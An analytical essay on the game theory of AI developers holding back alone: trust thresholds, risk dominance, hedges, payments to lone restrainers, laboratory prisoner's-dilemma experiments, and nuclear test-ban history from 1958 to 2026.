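# Hedges, latent capacity and outside guarantees that reduce the cost of restraining AI development alone

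## The loss from holding back alone

A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI. Any one of them could slow its work, pause it, or choose not to build a dangerous capability. The usual objection is that a rival would carry on. The party that held back would then lose its position and gain little safety, because someone else would build the dangerous system anyway. Fear of this outcome can keep both sides racing even when each would prefer that both stop.

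The fear of holding back alone is much older than AI. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He reasoned that if both countries built, the two lines would cancel each other out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so he concluded that Britain should build. Jervis (1978) reprints the passage in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article on why states that want peace still arm against each other, and points out that Nicholson never considered the possibility that neither country would build.

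Nicholson's case rests largely on comparing the outcome of building alongside a rival with the outcome of not building while the rival does. The difference is the loss from holding back alone.

### Two rivals, four outcomes

Take two rivals. Each chooses between restraint (slowing, pausing or forgoing the dangerous capability) and racing (developing at full speed whatever the other does), and neither sees the other's choice first. One party's payoffs look like this:

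| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Party restrains** | R | S |
| **Party races** | T | P |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Racing is better than restraint whether the rival restrains (T > R) or races (P > S), so both sides race and get P, though both would have preferred R.

In an assurance game, R is larger than T, while P is still larger than S. Each party does best by doing whatever the other does, and both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit catches it, but he likes rabbit less than stag, and the others get nothing.

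In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, so a party has something to gain from cheating. In an assurance game, R is larger, and only fear can make a party race. Jervis lists some grounds for that fear: the other hunter may not understand the situation, may lose control of himself when he sees a rabbit, or may suspect a third hunter of being unreliable. A hunter who voices such doubts makes the problem worse by giving the others a reason to doubt him.

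Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game, because a party that cheats now loses later cooperation, which lowers the real value of T. It is unclear how much this helps with AI. If progress is fast enough, one successful sprint might settle the contest before anyone could punish the party that cheated.

### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose a party thinks its rival will restrain with probability p. On average, restraint pays p × R + (1 − p) × S, and racing pays p × T + (1 − p) × P. Restraint is the better choice when

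p × (R − T) > (1 − p) × (P − S).

The bracket on the left, R − T, is the *gain from keeping faith*: what a party gains by restraining when its rival restrains. The bracket on the right, P − S, is its *exposure*: what it loses by restraining when its rival races. In an assurance game both are positive, and solving for p gives

p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The fraction on the right is the *trust threshold*, the lowest probability of the rival holding back that makes it worthwhile for a party to do the same. A party with a threshold of 0.9 needs to be at least 90% sure that its rival will hold back, while a party with a threshold of 0.1 can hold back even if it expects its rival not to.

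Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the same inequality and derive five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. One is greater confidence that the other side will cooperate, and the other four concern the payoffs: a high R ("Shared Upside"), a small loss from cooperating when the other side doesn't ("Low Exposure"), a low T ("Low Advantage") and a low P ("Shared Downside"). Their "Low Exposure" refers to S alone, whereas exposure as P − S compares the lone restrainer's payoff with what it would get in an open race. Cooperating in their paper also requires less than a pause, since a company only has to keep its spending on safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level and can go on competing in everything else.

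They add that trust and payoffs affect each other. If one company can see that its rival has less to lose by holding back, it has more reason to expect the rival to do so, and needs less persuading to hold back itself. Protection that the other company can see may therefore encourage restraint more than the protected company's threshold alone would suggest.

### Risk dominance

An assurance game has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a joint race, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the parties will reach. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, proposed risk dominance as one way to choose. Roughly, an outcome is risk dominant if its action is the better bet when neither party knows what the other will do. When the two parties have the same payoffs, restraint is risk dominant if R − T is larger than P − S, or equivalently if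 the trust threshold is below one half.

Rivals are seldom equally exposed. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea and politically stable, could wait to act on the Continent until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, would by then have been in grave danger, so it intervened early and often. Under Harsanyi and Selten's criterion for unequal parties, restraint is risk dominant if the product of the two parties' gains from keeping faith exceeds the product of their exposures.

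Suppose two sides each gain 2 from holding back when the other does too, but one would lose 6 by holding back alone and the other would lose 1. Racing is risk dominant because the product of the losses, 6, exceeds the product of the gains, 4. If protection for the more exposed side cuts its loss from 6 to 3, the product of the losses falls to 3 and restraint becomes risk dominant, without any protection for the other side.

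(There is an odd corollary. Halving the safer party's exposure, from 1 to 0.5, would reverse the result as well, and at less expense. The comparison of products is equivalent to asking whether the two trust thresholds add up to less than 1, so a rival who is very easy to persuade can make up for one who is hard to persuade. But the exposed party would still need to be 75 percent sure of its rival, and it may not find the arithmetic much comfort.)

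Game theorists have since derived the same rule without assuming even odds, for parties that know something about each other. In their model, each party observes the payoffs with a small error. For some true values racing is best whatever the rival does, and for others restraint is. A party whose reading falls just outside the region where racing is always best must allow that the rival's reading fell inside it, and so it races too. A party whose reading is slightly more favourable to restraint must then allow that its rival will race for this reason, and so on. The same reasoning extends restraint from the opposite end. The two ranges meet where a party gives its rival about even odds of racing and is indifferent between racing and restraint, which is the boundary of risk dominance. Rival laboratories and rival governments surely do see each other's payoffs imprecisely.

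Risk dominance does not always predict how people play. Harsanyi and Selten gave it lower priority than a outcome that was better for everybody, so in their full theory the players hunt the stag. Harsanyi later changed his mind and gave priority to risk dominance. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a game in which one outcome was both better and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the strategy that leads to it.

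An argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which Harsanyi and Selten take up in their postscript, suggests that talk alone adds little. As long as T is larger than P, a party that intends to race still wants its rival to restrain, and will promise whatever brings that about. A party that does intend to restrain makes the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. Something therefore has to change in the payoffs or in what each side can verify.

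### Which game AI development is

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, depends a good deal on how dangerous the winner's system would be. A small model illustrates this. Joint restraint gives each side a payoff of zero. If one side wins a race and keeps control of its system, it gains W and the loser loses W. With probability d, the winner loses control, and both sides lose D in the resulting catastrophe. If both race, each wins half the time.

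Racing alone then beats joint restraint only while d is below W / (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, the game is an assurance game, and some writers conclude that an agreement to stop could work even at modest estimates of the danger, provided each side could be sure that the other would stop too.

When d is exactly 10 percent, the gain from keeping the agreement is zero, so the trust threshold is 1 and a party would hold back only if it were certain its rival would too. In this model, a party's exposure if it holds back alone is (1 − d) × W, and the gain from keeping the agreement exceeds this only when d is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, two parties would keep an agreement if each fully expected the other to, but a party unsure of its rival would race. A device that protects a party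 holding back alone could be enough to change its decision in that range, but is not enough by itself when d is below 10 percent.

The numbers depend on the model's assumptions that the harm from losing the race is no greater than the benefit of winning it, and that only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe.

### One example, several devices

Let both parties have R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, in arbitrary units. Exposure is 4, the gain from keeping faith is 2, and the trust threshold is 4/6, or 2/3. Both parties want joint restraint, but each will race unless it is at least two-thirds sure the other will hold back.

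Suppose an outsider promises to pay 3 to any party that restrains while its rival races. S rises to 3, exposure falls to 1, and the threshold drops to 1/3. If the promise leads both sides to restrain, the outsider pays nothing.

Jervis describes a proposal of this kind, a "safety net" that would have guaranteed white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He argues that it would have made them more likely to stay. Most were willing to stay if the others did, but in a general exodus the last to go would get the least for their houses and have the most trouble finding a country to take them. Anyone who expected an exodus therefore wanted to leave early, and the guarantee would have made that less urgent by reducing what they stood to lose by waiting.

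Who pays matters a great deal. If the party that races alone has to pay the 3, the payment both raises S to 3 and lowers T to 5. Exposure is again 1, but the gain from keeping faith rises to 5, so the threshold is 1/6.

A restrainer can also protect itself with a hedge, which is anything it keeps or buys to limit its loss if the rival races, such as a research team kept together and ready to resume work. If the hedge adds 3 to S but takes 0.5 from the payoff of every party that restrains, whether or not the rival does, R becomes 9.5 and S becomes 2.5. Exposure and gain are then both 1.5, so the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a smaller improvement than the free payment brought.

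But a team that can resume quickly can also cheat quickly. Suppose the same hedge also raises T by 1, to 9, because a party that breaks the agreement now gets further before its rival reacts. Exposure stays at 1.5, but the gain from keeping the agreement shrinks to 0.5. The threshold is then 3/4, which is worse than with no hedge.

| Device | R | S | T | P | Exposure | Gain from keeping faith | Trust threshold |
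|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Outsider pays the lone restrainer 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Lone racer pays the lone restrainer 3 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Hedge that costs restrainers 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| The same hedge, also raising T by 1 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3/4 |

### A test for any device

For a symmetric pair, restraint is risk dominant when R − T is larger than P − S. Move the terms around and the condition becomes

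R + S > T + P.

The left side is twice the expected payoff from restraint when the other side is equally likely to restrain or race, and the right side is twice the expected payoff from racing. A device therefore helps a symmetric pair when it raises R + S by more than it raises T + P, and it makes restraint risk dominant if the difference exceeds the original shortfall. In the example, the sums start at 10 and 12. They become 13 and 12 if the outsider pays, and 13 and 9 if the lone racer pays.

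Written this way, the condition includes P, which is easy to overlook. If an insurer pays 3 to any party whose rival races, whether or not the insured party held back, S rises from 0 to 3 and P rises from 4 to 7. Exposure stays at 4 and the threshold at 2/3, so the insurance gives the party no more reason to hold back. Jervis makes a related point about states. He argues that a state is in the best position when it loses little if others exploit it but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down. If a state would lose little in either case, others have less assurance that it will cooperate, and they arm against it.

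A hedge can pass the test on sums and still raise the trust threshold, as the last row of the table shows. That hedge raises R + S by 2 and T + P by only 1, so at even odds it narrows racing's advantage over restraint but does not eliminate it. A party that puts the chance of its rival restraining at 70 percent, however, would restrain without the hedge but race with it. When a device raises T or lowers R, it is therefore also necessary to check whether exposure has fallen relative to the gain from keeping faith.

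Protecting a rival raises the same difficulty. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to act out of fear. Jervis accepts this logic but warns that the rival may use its new protection as a shield for hostile acts. In the terms used here, the shelters raise the rival's S and may also raise its T.

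### Where protection stops working

If T is larger than R, raising S alone cannot make joint restraint stable. If T in the example is 12, a party facing a restraining rival still gains 2 by racing, however generously an outsider compensates the lone restrainer. Worse, if the compensation lifts S above P, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side wants to race if the other will hold back and to hold back if the other will race. Jervis arrives at Chicken differently, by making the joint race so damaging that even being exploited is preferable. He describes how players can gain by binding themselves in advance, cultivating a reputation for irrationality or pretending not to understand. A party that convinces its rival that it will race no matter what gets T, because the rival then holds back. Joint restraint becomes stable only if a device lowers T below R, through penalties or early detection,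 or raises R above T.

The outcome is better where R already exceeds T. There, once S exceeds P, restraint is the best reply to either choice, and mutual racing is no longer stable. In the original example, a payment of more than 4 achieves this, and a payment of more than 2 is enough to make restraint risk dominant. These results assume that the restrainer believes the payment will be made.

The payment can also be too large. If S is larger than R, which in the example means a payment above 10, a party does better when its rival betrays it than when the rival keeps the agreement. It then has a reason to provoke a breach, or to allege one that never happened. Even payments well below that level create some moral hazard, meaning that a party protected against a loss takes less care to avoid it. A party that would lose only a little if betrayed has little reason to pay for inspectors.

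The four payoffs are also estimates that people can dispute. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Jervis describes this as a disagreement about the size of the loss from holding back. He adds that a party that would lose little from being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while a more vulnerable one has to act on its guess. Payoffs can also change, because new leaders come to power with new aims and no government can bind its successors. Askell and colleagues add that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without having decided to, and that two companies may honestly disagree about whether one of them has kept an agreement.

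Governments, economists and AI companies have tried or proposed several ways to change these payoffs. Experimenters can raise S directly in a laboratory game and count how many more people cooperate. Nuclear powers that stopped testing kept laboratories and test sites ready to resume. Japan and Iran have held latent capacity, the skills, materials and facilities for building a weapon quickly, which protects its owner but also shortens the time the owner would need to cheat. South Korea and Ukraine gave up nuclear options or arsenals and looked to stronger states for their security. Parties can also place deposits in escrow with a third party, which releases them to the victim of a breach. A dominant assurance contract binds its signers only if enough others sign, and pays them a bonus if too few do. Among AI companies, the nearest equivalents are a lead large enough to allow for caution,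 the capacity to restart quickly, and pledges that depend on what competitors do. Proposals for a pause between the United States and China combine several of these devices. States with no frontier AI of their own would be relying on the restraint of others, and may ask for access and protection in return for staying out of the race.

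## Laboratory games that cushion the lone cooperator

In a laboratory, an experimenter can protect the party that restrains alone by changing one number in a payoff table. Economists have done this in two kinds of prisoner's dilemma, with quite different results. When two strangers played once, a higher S barely changed how many of them cooperated. When the same pair might go on playing, it mattered a good deal, perhaps almost as much as a lower T. (To cooperate here means to restrain, and to defect means to race.)

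### Strangers who play once

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, kept R at 500 points and set T at 600 or 800 and P at 200 or 400. They used a low and a higher S for each combination, making eight games in four pairs that differ only in S. They recruited 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, though 39 of the online workers dropped out. Participants played all eight games and learned nothing about anyone's choices until the end, when the experimenters paid out one game picked at random. Another 1,609 online workers played a single game each.

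The last three columns show the percentage who cooperated, first with the low S and then with the higher one.

| T | P | S | Exposure | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 20 → 90 | 180 → 110 | 45 → 49 | 60 → 59 | 64 → 61 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 → 90 | 180 → 110 | 38 → 36 | 40 → 47 | 53 → 59 |
| 600 | 400 | 40 → 180 | 360 → 220 | 33 → 38 | 48 → 50 | 50 → 47 |
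| 800 | 400 | 40 → 180 | 360 → 220 | 28 → 28 | 42 → 45 | 53 → 56 |

Cooperation rose in seven of the twelve comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The average rise was less than 2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lowering T from 800 to 600 had a larger effect on people who played all eight games, raising cooperation by about 9 percentage points among the students and 11 among the online workers. Cooperation hardly changed among people who played only one game. Gächter and colleagues suspect that people notice a temptation more when they have just seen a smaller one. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gaechter, Lee and Sefton (2020) called curbing temptation the most important way to improve cooperation. The single-game results make that conclusion harder to defend.

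The comparison slightly favors lowering T, because that change removed two-thirds of what a player could gain by cheating a cooperative partner (300 points became 100), while raising S removed only about two-fifths of the lone cooperator's exposure. But even per point, lowering T had roughly twice the effect in the eight-game sessions. The estimates are imprecise. Among the students, the regression in Gächter and colleagues implies that the higher S added about 3 percentage points (95 percent interval about −1 to 7.5), so a modest benefit remains possible.

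If players care only about money, theory gives no reason to expect a benefit from raising S. T exceeds R in all eight games, so no trust threshold exists below 1, either before or after the change. But between 28 and 64 percent of players cooperated anyway, so many of them evidently cared about something besides money. Suppose a player dislikes cheating a cooperative partner as much as losing 200 points. With T at 600 and P at 200, the higher S lowers that player's threshold from 180/280, or 64 percent, to 110/210, or 52 percent. A player who thought the other had a 60 percent chance of cooperating should then switch from defecting to cooperating.

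Few people seem to have done so. Gächter and colleagues suggest that this is because the risk of being exploited matters only to players who expect the other to defect, and most of those want to defect anyway. The cushion also barely changed players' estimates of their partner's cooperation, even though each player could see that the other had the same protection. Askell and colleagues would expect trust to grow in that situation. Some of the choices look like noise, since 37 percent of the students cooperated at least once in a game with the low S while defecting in the matching game with the higher S.

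Lowering P did raise cooperation in both designs. Gächter and colleagues take this as evidence that people respond to how much better joint cooperation is than joint defection. However, whenever they lowered P, they lowered S in proportion, which also halved the exposure, for instance from 220 points to 110. Some of the effect they attribute to the joint gain could therefore come from the smaller exposure.

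### A partial cushion and a complete one

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about one-shot games. The economist Friederike Mengel compared 73 of them in 2018 and found that exposure explained cooperation rates best, while temptation explained nothing once she allowed for the other payoffs. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data, they first dropped seven games that were not strict prisoner's dilemmas, because a lone cooperator's payoff (S) equalled the payoff from joint defection (P) or, in two games, exceeded it. Without those seven, the estimated effect of exposure fell by almost half. It nearly vanished when they also dropped the games in which the players' combined payoff is at least as large when one exploits the other as when both cooperate, though that left only 36 games.

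Gächter and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt Mengel's result, and for ordinary prisoner's dilemmas it is. It may also mean that complete protection works differently from partial protection. In all eight of their games, S is well below P, so the lone cooperator always has a good deal to lose. People who don't respond when that loss shrinks might plausibly respond when it disappears, as it does once S reaches P. Seven games from different laboratories are too few to establish this, but it seems well worth testing directly.

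Gächter and colleagues also review a 2001 experiment in which Ahn, Ostrom and others varied T and S separately while holding R and P fixed. Temptation again had the greater effect on cooperation, but players learned the outcome after each game, and these outcomes affected their later choices. Two later sets of experiments, by Au and colleagues and by Ng and Au, suggest that an average can hide opposite reactions. Risk-averse players cooperated more when cooperating was less risky, while risk-seeking players cooperated more when it was riskier. Their measure of risk combines all four payoffs, so changing S alone might not divide players this way.

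### Pairs who may go on playing

Repetition changes what a cushion can do. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) reports experiments in which, after each round, a random draw decided whether a pair would play another. The 200 subjects were split into ten groups of 20. Each group played 11 repeated games with the same set of payoffs, or 8 where the chance of another round was highest. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined these data with those of 14 other papers and put all the payoffs on one scale, with R at 1 and P at 0.

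In a game with T at 2 and a 75 percent chance of another round, play lasts four rounds on average. Suppose each player either always defects, or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Two players with the second plan earn 1 per round, or 4 on average. A player who always defects against such a partner gets 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the partner gets S and then nothing. Two players who always defect earn 0. Against a partner with the second plan, cooperating therefore earns 4 − 2 = 2 more than always defecting, although T is larger than R in every round. This makes the repeated game an assurance game with a trust threshold.

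This simplification seems reasonable. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that three plans account for most of what people do: the two just described and tit for tat, which copies the other's last move and gives the same four payoffs when set against constant defection. (Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, argues for a different pattern, in which players randomise after a round in which only one of them cooperated.)

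Their collection includes four versions of this game that differ only in S. The last column gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game, by which point they had some experience.

| S | Exposure | Trust threshold | Subjects | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 8 | 0.80 | 20 | 0% |
| −1 | 1 | 0.33 | 42 | 40% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 114 | 54% |
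| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 56 | 59% |

The older theory of repeated games predicts no difference between these rows, because its criterion is only whether cooperation could last between two players who already expect it of each other, which does not depend on S. Blonski and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion that also counts exposure, and found that cooperation matched their prediction where the two criteria differed. Their criterion amounts to requiring a trust threshold of no more than one half, which is risk dominance applied to the two plans.

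The drop to zero comes from a single session with an extreme exposure, eight times the whole gain from cooperation. The two bottom rows come from other laboratories, so the small differences between them and the row above may have other causes. A low threshold doesn't guarantee that most subjects cooperate. In another group run by Blonski and colleagues, the threshold was 0.19 and only 8 of the 20 subjects cooperated.

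### Exposure against temptation

Blonski and colleagues' criterion gives exposure the same weight as temptation (T − R), and some of their games allow a rough check. Two of the games had a combined temptation and exposure of 4. Both were 2 in the first game, while temptation was 0.5 and exposure 3.5 in the second. With a 75 percent chance of another round, 32 percent of subjects cooperated in the first game and 1 of 20 in the second, which suggests that exposure did more harm. With an 87.5 percent chance, the figures were 35 and 30 percent. In another pair of games, where the sum was 2, cooperation was higher in the game with more exposure. It was 40 percent when temptation and exposure were both 1, and 50 percent when temptation was 0.75 and exposure 1.25. Most of these figures come from groups of 20 subjects.

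The full collection is more informative, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate how much cooperation falls when exposure or temptation grows by one unit. A unit is the difference between the payoffs from joint cooperation and joint defection.

| Repeated game | Fall per unit of exposure | Fall per unit of temptation |
|---|---|---|
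| First | 5.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Seventh | 8.4 points | 12.2 points |
| Fifteenth | 14.4 points | 15.6 points |

Cutting exposure was at first about 70 percent as effective as cutting temptation, and almost as effective after long practice. The last row is the least certain because fewer than half the subjects played that many games and Blonski and colleagues' groups, which faced very large exposures, had stopped by then.

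The starting threshold also appears to matter. When it was below one half, lowering it by 0.1 was associated with about 9 percentage points more cooperation in the seventh game and 11 in the fifteenth. Above one half, the same reduction was associated with about 4 points more in the seventh game and had no clear effect in the fifteenth. The difference between the two slopes is not statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the theory. A cushion that lowers a party's threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 might achieve very little by itself.

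The most likely reason the cushion worked here but not in the one-shot games is that cooperation was sometimes the best reply here. Experience alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection contains two one-shot games with nearly the same temptation but exposures of 3 and 0.83, and 12 percent of experienced subjects cooperated in each. Protecting the lone restrainer helps people who want to cooperate but are afraid to. If the single race for frontier AI rewards cheating even against a rival that cooperates, the one-shot results are more relevant, and they are discouraging.

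People may also adjust quickly if the game changes. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, had anonymous players move between a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither good outcomes in the stag hunt nor bad outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to the other game. This is encouraging for rivals with a long record of racing, but it also suggests that a record of joint restraint would be poor protection if cheating later became profitable.

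### What a few dollars cannot test

Players in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues earned an average of about £5 or between $3 and $5, and even those whose partners cheated earned something. Gächter and colleagues cite other experiments in which higher stakes made little difference, but one of those experiments used stakes of one dollar. A government that fears for its ability to defend itself may believe that no payment could make up for the loss, in which case nobody can raise S with money.

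Subjects could also practise. In their first repeated game, cooperation was 19 points higher where it was risk dominant than where it was not, and by the seventh game the gap was 40 points. Rivals building frontier AI might get only one attempt, so they could behave like beginners.

Anonymous players cannot inspect each other or build a reputation over decades, but they also have no old grievances. Each player decides alone, whereas a government or a company has factions that may disagree about the payoffs. In the games described here, both players had the same cushion, so the results provide little evidence about whether protecting only the more exposed side would be enough.

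The largest gap may be that payment is certain in the laboratory, where the computer records who defected and the experimenter always pays. In the earlier example, an outsider's promise of 3 to a lone restrainer cut the trust threshold from 2/3 to 1/3. If the restrainer sees only an even chance of being paid, the promise is worth 1.5 and the threshold falls only to 5/9. Restraint becomes risk dominant only when the restrainer puts the chance of payment above two-thirds.

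The players in these games also did not have to buy their protection. A party that pays for insurance against betrayal while it restrains gives its rival some evidence that it means to restrain, since the policy is useless to a party that races. The evidence is weak if the premium is low. In the same example, a party planning to race would pay up to 4, the difference between T and P, for a policy if buying it persuaded the rival to hold back.

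## Readiness to resume: nuclear test bans and disarmament

A party that keeps the means to resume work quickly does not depend on anyone else's promise to pay. The nuclear powers have hedged in this way since the early 1960s. The United States came to want this hedge after the Soviet Union became the first to break a pause in nuclear testing.

### The pause of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban, though no treaty bound them to stop. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had stayed out of the moratorium, tested its first bomb the next month, but the other three kept to it until 31 August 1961, when Khrushchev announced that his country would resume testing. The first Soviet test came a day later. The moratorium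 had lasted 34 months, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

American intelligence agencies gave two kinds of reason for the Soviet return to testing in their *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961). Soviet generals and weapon designers wanted tests, most urgently for missile defences. Soviet leaders had also probably believed that spring that the United States would soon resume testing and take the blame. They had some grounds for this belief, since the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the pause so that American designers could test small battlefield weapons. Better protection for a country that kept to the pause alone might have preserved the moratorium if fear had been the only motive, but it could have done little about generals who wanted the test data.

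The United States could respond quickly only at the Nevada Test Site, which received word to prepare on 1 September. Some of the Los Alamos laboratory's teams had heard slightly before the other agencies there and had collected vehicles, radios and telephones ahead of the rush. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and announced the first of them ten days later, in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption*. Because of fallout, the Nevada tests had to be small and mostly underground, and large atmospheric tests had to take place in the Pacific. During the moratorium, military planners had favoured keeping a small permanent staff for such tests and borrowing forces if policy changed.

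American tests in the Pacific began in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. By then the Soviet Union had carried out some 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons. Unreadiness explains only part of the delay, because Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* also reported months of hesitation and debate in Washington.

It is hard to say how much the United States lost. When Khrushchev announced the new tests, the White House called the American stockpile wholly adequate for defence. A few months later, according to Time, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up. The risk to the United States was probably modest, because a country with thousands of warheads can fall behind in weapon design for some time before it is in danger.

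But the Soviet Union could also try to keep what it had gained. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, September 29* (1961), General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the defence secretary that he expected Moscow to offer another moratorium as soon as its tests were over. A party that prepares in secret, tests and then proposes a new ban keeps its results while asking its rival not to test in response. Early in 1962 Kennedy said he would demand inspection of preparations for tests as well as of the tests themselves.

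### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* (1963) supported ratification, with conditions.

The Chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in high-yield weapons and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up, while the Soviets could probably close their own gap in small weapons by testing underground. They worried less about secret cheating than about the Soviets abruptly abandoning the treaty and beginning a full series of atmospheric tests, much as they had in 1961. Cheating in outer space would be difficult and expensive, detection elsewhere was fairly likely, and the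 Chiefs judged the possible gains minor relative to the overall military balance, provided the United States kept adequate safeguards.

They asked for four safeguards, which officials later labelled A to D:

- **A:** a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests.
- **B:** modern laboratories, with research that would attract good scientists and keep them.
- **C:** the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
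- **D:** better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Readiness would be of little use if the government could not decide to act on it. A month earlier, *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* had warned that evidence of a violation would nearly always be somewhat ambiguous, and that the United States might find it hard to justify leaving the treaty even when its own experts were sure. The Chiefs' most serious reservation was the fear that euphoria in the West would make the public and the allies unwilling to keep paying for defence.

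The government built the capacity to resume testing. In September 1964 the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* reported plans for a dry run near Johnston Island in the Pacific, with aircraft and unloaded weapons. The aim was to be able to test in the atmosphere within two or three months of a Soviet breach of the test ban. An October 1968 plan scheduled the first tests for two months after a decision to resume, and later ones, including high-altitude shots and trials against naval targets, over the following 22 months.

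The programme later shrank. Officials discontinued the joint exercises, cut contractor support by about half and put off buying equipment until a president decided to test. They told Congress that these changes would delay the first test and make a test series take longer. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless rated support for readiness as adequate in a report on the period to September 1976. Congress stopped paying for the standby base on Johnston Atoll in 1993, about thirty years after the treaty.

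Readiness probably won votes for the treaty. The Chiefs had made their support depend on the safeguards. In the Senate debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a senator who feared that the Soviets might break their word cited Kennedy's assurance that the country would stay ready to test in the air and the sea. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Fifteen supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it, which seems possible if the Chiefs had opposed it.

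There is less evidence that readiness made the ban easier to abandon. A country ready to test within two months of a Soviet breach could test just as soon after deciding to leave the treaty for its own reasons, but neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again. The most likely reason is that both could still test most of what they wanted underground, so they had little to gain by leaving. They had also given up less by signing. The National Security Archive credits the treaty with ending fallout from the superpowers' tests, but argues that it furthered their arms race by making underground testing routine.

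### A ban with no exceptions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, so the six safeguards President Clinton announced for it in August 1995 could not include underground tests. He replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, a programme that checks ageing warheads with computer simulations, lasers, X-ray machines and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. He kept the laboratories, the work on detection and a basic ability to test again, and he asked for better intelligence on other countries' weapons. Under the final safeguard, if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer vouch for a type of weapon essential to deterrence, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test the weapon.

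Clinton's government required the ability to conduct a nuclear test within two to three years, roughly ten times the interval planned for atmospheric tests in the 1960s. In 2003 Congress set a goal of 18 months, but the Energy Department later returned to the longer period. In the late 2010s it estimated that a simple explosion would take six to ten months to prepare, a fully instrumented test two to three years, and a test to develop a new capability about five years.

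The safeguards did not persuade the Senate this time, and in October 1999 it rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Party politics played a part, but many opponents also doubted that stewardship could permanently replace testing, or that anyone could detect very small secret tests. The ban that the Senate approved in 1963 had let weapons testing continue underground, but in 1999 the Senate would have had to rely on methods that were only a few years old.

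The United States, Russia and China have all signed the treaty, but the United States and China never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to match the American position, but said it would not test unless the United States did. Satellite photographs published that year showed new building or digging at all three countries' test sites.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then told his officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian nuclear tests, while China urged the United States to keep to its testing moratorium. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret explosive test in June 2020, which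 China denied.

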